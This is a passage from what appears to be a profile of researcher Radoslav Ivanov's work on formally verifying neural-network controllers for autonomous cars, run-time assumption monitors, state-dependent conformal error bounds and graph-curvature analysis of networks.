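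An algorithm finds candidate regions by simulating the car and fitting boxes around the results. On the 1.5-metre-wide track, the resulting entry region was 75 to 83 centimetres from the left wall, with the car at top speed and heading within about a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. The region is 24 centimetres long because the car travels that far between two commands.

One network steers the car through 90-degree turns and straight segments, and another steers it through 120-degree turns. Other networks choose between them. These can mistake a sharp turn for a straight segment when the corner is out of LiDAR range, so the proof also covers their mistakes. Because straight segments can be longer than any fixed simulation, Ivanov and colleagues used induction to prove that the car keeps returning to a small set of safe states as it moves forward.

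The method also made training easier. None of the single networks they trained on a complete track produced a safe lap. But the proofs were slow. The proof for each kind of turn was split into 1,000 pieces, which took an average of 6 to 12 hours each, depending on the turn. The four turns add up to about 36,500 hours of computation, or some 19 days on an 80-core machine in constant use. These results are for a simulated car with 21 LiDAR rays.

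### Checking the assumptions while the machine runs

Verisig depends on smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, whereas ReLUs are probably the most common choice in practice. Ivanov and colleagues suggest replacing a ReLU with a smooth approximation, but the result would then apply to the approximation rather than the original network. They also split the starting sets by hand and left automatic splitting to future work. Faster computers and better algorithms can make the splitting easier, but they can't correct a wrong model of the plant or its sensors, as the reflective hallway showed.

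Ivanov's group responded to that problem with run-time monitoring. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland, Ivanov and colleagues (2021) start from a completed proof and list the assumptions that are sufficient for safety. For each assumption, they build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and they adjust the monitor so that its estimates match how often the assumption is true. They then use a formula to combine the monitors' estimates into one. For example, if safety needs two independent assumptions with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, the combined estimate is their product, 0.855. Without independence, the probability that both hold could be as low as 0.85.

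Ruchkin and colleagues prove limits on how far the combined estimate can be from the true chance of safety, as long as each monitor's own error has a known limit. The estimate is a probability rather than a guarantee, and the machine still needs a safe response when that probability drops. For the racing car, a monitor that detected missing rays would help only if the car could then stop or switch to another sensor.

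### Rival tools

Much of the evidence that Verisig outperforms other tools comes from its own developers. On the cruise control problem, they compared it with NNV, which represents reachable sets as geometric shapes called star sets. NNV's sets were two to three times larger by the end, but Verisig took 50 to 100 percent longer. In the tests of Verisig 2.0, NNV proved none of the properties it was given. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this mostly to NNV's focus on ReLU networks, which the tests didn't include.

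Verisig also took part in ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition between verification tools, in 2019 and 2021. In 2021, the three tools in the category for neural network controllers were Verisig, NNV and JuliaReach, and they worked on seven problems. A later algorithm, which switches between Taylor models and simpler shapes called zonotopes, was the first to analyse all the problems from that competition.

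A newer tool soon outperformed Verisig 2.0. *POLAR-Express* (2023) presents this tool and compares it with six others on a varied set of problems. The new tool had the shortest running times and the tightest reachable sets.

Other researchers avoid step-by-step reachable sets. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, used a logic for hybrid systems to prove that a car on a single motorway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, however long the trip. Their proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary. They also found inconsistencies between the problem's written specification and the simulator that came with it, and even after they tried to fix these, many counterexamples remained. Verisig's single-corner proof for the racing car covers only seven seconds of driving, but it applies to a specific trained network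 that steers directly from LiDAR readings.

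## What has he worked on at Rensselaer, and what has he said about safety?

At RPI, Ivanov has worked mainly on safety guarantees for machines that use neural networks to interpret sensor data that is hard to model, such as camera images. Verisig could verify a car that steers by LiDAR because geometry predicts how far each ray travels before it hits a wall, but even that model was wrong for reflective surfaces. Cameras are harder because no practical equation predicts every pixel of an image from the car's position.

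Geng and colleagues describe three ways to deal with the missing model, each with a drawback. Engineers can write a model of the sensor from physics, but it will leave out effects such as reflected rays. They can train another network to generate realistic images, but it is hard for verification tools to track individual pixels around a closed loop, and the generated images may not match real ones. Or they can rely entirely on statistics from test runs, but this ignores what they already know, such as the car's equations of motion, and makes the guarantees looser. Geng and colleagues also cite accidents, including a pedestrian crash in which a Cruise robotaxi made technical errors and a collision with a utility pole that led Waymo to recall 672 vehicles.

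### The project with Ivan Ruchkin

Ivanov and Ruchkin lead an NSF project on this problem under award 2403615 and a companion award. The project runs from 15 June 2024 to 31 May 2027. Their project poster, *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, lists a budget of $499,000 and four students: Thomas Waite and Shuhang Tan at RPI, and Yuang Geng and Trevor Turnquist at Florida.

The "bridge" in the title connects neural networks to symbolic components, the estimators and controllers that people write from known models. Some of these components work properly only if the errors in their inputs follow a bell curve, and others only if the errors stay within a fixed bound. A network's errors may do neither. University of Florida's *Ruchkin Works to Make Cyber-Physical Systems Safer and More Predictable* gives the example of sudden sun glare, which can spoil a camera's data. Ivanov's doctoral work on sensor fusion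 has the same weakness, because it needs an interval that contains the true value, and a neural network has no manufacturer's specification from which to derive one.

CPS-VO's *Collaborative Research*, the award's public summary, describes two directions. Extrinsic calibration leaves the trained network unchanged and adjusts its outputs, or their stated uncertainty, to suit the next component. Intrinsic calibration trains the network for that component from the start, by adding a penalty for violating the component's assumptions to the usual penalty for wrong answers. The network may become less accurate as a result, but this can be worthwhile. For example, a controller that tolerates errors of up to 10 centimetres is safer with a network that is always 8 centimetres off than with one that is usually 1 centimetre off and occasionally 50.

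Calibration also has to handle temporary sensor faults and give outputs that make physical sense over time. For example, a position estimate shouldn't jump farther than the car can travel between two readings.

### Error bounds that depend on the machine's state

State-dependent conformal prediction is an extrinsic method. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, introduced it in February 2025, and Geng and colleagues extended it that December. Both papers replace the sensor and the network with a single equation:

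y = g(x) + v

Here x is the machine's true state, g(x) is the quantity the network should output, such as the car's position, and v is the network's error. The controller acts on y. Since engineers know the controller and the equations of motion, they need only a bound on v, not a model of the images.

Conformal prediction provides this bound from past errors. Suppose that engineers have N past errors, sorted from smallest to largest, and that the next error comes from the same source. The new error is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. With a probability of at least 1 − α, it is therefore no larger than the past error in place

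⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest. If the formula gives a place beyond N, the data are too few for any finite bound.

Each run of the machine produces a series of related errors, since a blurred image at one step makes another more likely at the next. Engineers could bound the error at each step separately and divide α among the steps, but with 90 steps and α = 0.05, each step would get about 0.00056, and a finite bound would require at least 1,799 past runs. A 2024 method by Matthew Cleaveland, Lars Lindemann and Ivanov's former advisers Lee and Pappas avoids this by treating each run as a whole and allowing larger errors at some times than others. Waite and colleagues argue that errors often depend more on the machine's state than on the time. For instance, images blur at high speed, and LiDAR rays reflect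 at particular angles.

Their method starts with runs that record both the true states and the network's outputs. In the December study, Geng and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs of Mountain Car, a problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the error bounds and 2,000 for testing.

Straight cuts divide the state space into regions. A genetic algorithm chooses where to cut. It starts with 1,000 random candidates, and in each of 100 rounds it keeps the better half and refills the pool by combining and altering the survivors. Candidates score badly if they lead to large error bounds, especially in regions that the machine visits often or early in a run. Early errors matter more because they have longer to grow in the reachable sets.

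For each region, the researchers then take the largest error that each run produced there. Errors within a run are related, but these maxima come from separate runs, so the ranking formula applies to them. The formula gives region i an error bound ηᵢ that fails with probability at most αᵢ. The chance that at least one bound fails is no more than the sum of the αᵢ, which the researchers set equal to α.

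More regions keep large errors in one place from inflating the bound everywhere else, but they also leave each region a smaller share of α. If all 1,500 runs cross every region and α is 0.05, a single region would use the 1,426th smallest error, while each of seven regions with equal shares would have to use the 1,491st, the tenth largest. Waite and colleagues divided α equally, while Geng and colleagues also let the genetic algorithm choose the shares.

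Finally, Verisig computes reachable sets as usual, but whenever the state is in region i, it adds every possible error between −ηᵢ and ηᵢ to the network's output. If the error bounds hold throughout a run, the sets contain the machine's true state at every step. With α = 0.05, the probability of this is at least 95%.

### Merging branches

A reachable set that crosses the boundary between two regions creates two branches, because each part has a different error bound. Different commands create additional branches, as in the quadrotor proof.

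Geng and colleagues therefore set a maximum number of branches. When a step produces more, an algorithm groups branches whose centres are close together and encloses each group in a single Taylor model. The new polynomial is the average of the old ones, and the new error interval is wide enough to cover every branch in the group. The result is still a valid enclosure, but it can contain states that the machine can't reach. For example, merging the position ranges 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.1 to 1.3 adds no new positions because the ranges overlap, but merging 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.8 to 2.0 adds the gap of 0.6 between them.

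### Results on two simulated cars

In the Mountain Car test, a network estimated the car's position from grey images of 400 by 600 pixels that the researchers had blurred. The controller was another network, which Verisig had already verified with exact readings. For each number of regions, the table gives the total width of the reachable sets over all 90 steps, using the better way of dividing α.

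| Method | Total size | Hours | Test runs within the error bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 regions | 4.360 | 256.0 | 95.2% |
| 6 regions | 4.841 | 163.0 | 94.7% |
| 4 regions | 5.254 | 110.6 | 95.2% |
| 3 regions | 6.016 | 99.5 | 96.1% |
| 2 regions | 9.496 | 96.4 | 95.2% |
| Best time-based result | 5.508 | 48.4 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-based bounds but took more than five times as long to compute. With two or three regions, the method was slower and less precise than that baseline. Letting the algorithm choose the shares of α made little difference. With six regions, it reduced the total from 4.933 to 4.841, and with seven, equal shares were slightly better.

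In the racing-car test, a network used 21 LiDAR rays to estimate how far the car was from a planned path and how far its heading was off. A particle filter then refined the estimates by tracking 2,000 guesses about the car's position and giving more weight to those that fitted the readings. A simple rule steered the car 15 degrees left or right. Each run lasted five seconds and covered one corner, where most of the large errors occurred.

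With nine regions, the reachable sets covered 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the time-based baseline's best run. Verisig proved that the car stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, compared with 19.99 for the baseline's best. The two baseline figures come from different runs, which took 195.5 and 198 hours, while the nine-region proof took 212.5. Geng and colleagues call their sets significantly smaller in both tests, but for the racing car the area was only about half a percent smaller and the gain in wall distance was about a centimetre. The regional error bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, more than the required 95%, so tighter bounds may be possible.

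The researchers repeated the nine-region proof with different limits on the number of branches:

| Maximum branches | Hours | Verified wall distance (cm) | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 335.8 | 20.95 | 2.446 |
| 300 | 212.5 | 20.95 | 2.456 |
| 100 | 109.4 | 20.95 | 2.614 |
| 50 | 73.7 | 19.92 | 3.063 |
| 25 | 49.3 | 8.99 | 3.885 |

A limit of 100 gave the same wall distance as a limit of 500 in a third of the time. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied, so later merging doesn't affect that distance. Raising the limit from 300 to 500 reduced the area by 0.010 square metres, nearly as much as the 0.013 difference between the two methods.

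The 95% guarantee applies only to new runs that match the runs used to set the error bounds. They must have the same controller and the same distribution of starting positions, and the network's errors must arise in the same way. In Mountain Car, the network was trained on images without blur, but the runs used to set the bounds were blurred like the test runs, so the test didn't check the bounds under new conditions. If a camera became dirty after engineers had set the bounds, the 95% figure would no longer apply. Even when the guarantee applies, up to 50 runs in 1,000 could leave the reachable sets, though a run that leaves them doesn't necessarily crash.

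### Finding the connections that matter

Ivanov has also studied the inside of networks with Shuhang Tan of RPI and with Jayson Sia and Paul Bogdan of the University of Southern California. They treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and connections as edges, and measure each edge's curvature. Researchers have used the same measure to find bottlenecks in road traffic and internet routing. For an edge of length d between points u and v, the curvature is

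κ = 1 − W/d

where W is the average distance from the neighbours of u to the neighbours of v when they are matched as cheaply as possible. If there are short ways around the edge, W is small and the curvature is positive. If nearly everything must cross the edge, W is larger than d and the curvature is negative. In one of their examples, an edge of length 1 is the only bridge between two clusters. W is about 1.93, which makes the curvature −0.93. In a neural network, they set an edge's length to 1 divided by the size of its weight, so strong connections are short.

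In *Analyzing Neural Network Robustness Using Graph Curvature* (2024), Tan, Sia and colleagues asked whether bottlenecks make a network easier to fool. They tested small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They called an image robust at a given level if no change of that size to its pixels altered the network's answer. They expected robust images to produce fewer edges with negative curvature, and summarised the curvatures in a score that rises with the number of such edges.

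The evidence was mixed. For a two-layer network trained with a penalty on large weights, the average score was 1.01 for images robust to changes of 0.03 and 0.81 for images robust to changes of 0.2. For a convolutional network, the kind most used for images, the score rose from 3.60 to 3.66. Tan and colleagues suggest the trend was weaker because this network has few edges per neuron.

They also conclude that more robust networks have fewer bottlenecks, but their averages suggest the opposite. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, raised the two-layer network's accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 68.5% for changes of 0.1. Its bottleneck score at that level was 1.26, compared with 0.91 with ordinary training. The score may therefore be useful for comparing images within one network but not for comparing networks.

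The same four researchers wrote the January 2026 preprint, *Analyzing Neural Network Information Flow Using Differential Geometry* (Tan, Sia and colleagues, 2026). They used curvature to rank connections by importance and tested the ranking by removing connections in order. Accuracy fell sharply when they started with the most negative curvature, but when they started with the most positive, it hardly changed until most of those connections were gone. RPI's faculty page, *Radoslav Ivanov*, lists a May 2026 paper by the same four in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, probably the final version of this work.

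They compared their curvature ranking with standard pruning methods, which remove connections to make a network smaller. The simplest method removes the connections with the smallest weights first. It did about as well as the curvature ranking on handwritten digits and on networks whose training had already pushed unneeded weights towards zero. On most networks for colour photographs, the curvature ranking found more connections that could be removed. Ten example images were enough to produce a useful ranking, but each took about 1,061 seconds, or nearly three hours for all ten, on a network that is small by current standards. Ranking by weight took a hundredth of a second. When they removed the smallest 43.6% of the weights before computing the curvature ranking, the time per image fell to 675 seconds.

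The group aims to understand and repair networks more than to shrink them. Tan and colleagues plan to retrain only the connections a network isn't using, which might correct a fault without disturbing what already works. In the 2024 paper, they also proposed a training penalty on bottleneck edges, which would fit the intrinsic direction of the NSF project.

### Recovery after failures, and his public statements

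Ivanov's 2025 Air Force award is for research on what a machine should do after something has gone wrong, which his earlier work with Ruchkin on run-time monitors did not resolve. According to RPI, the project combines machine learning with formal verification so that vehicles such as unmanned aircraft can respond to critical failures in real time and recover reliably.

In RPI's announcement of the award, Ivanov said autonomous machines are quickly coming into practical use, but "we still lack the tools to ensure they behave safely" after a failure. He said the research should produce systems that "recover in ways we can trust". In the 2024 paper on robustness, he and his coauthors called training robust networks "largely an unsolved and very challenging problem".

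His talks have dealt with engineering methods. At the University of Waterloo, he presented the racing-car study and his detector for drops in patients' oxygen. For a later seminar at the University of Florida, he kept the racing-car study but replaced the detector with the work on curvature, which he described as a way to understand safety vulnerabilities in neural networks. In his RPI course, students spend the first half on the weaknesses of machine learning models and ways to reduce them, then turn to control theory and the analysis of machines with neural network controllers, according to the course description, *Safe Autonomy* (2025).
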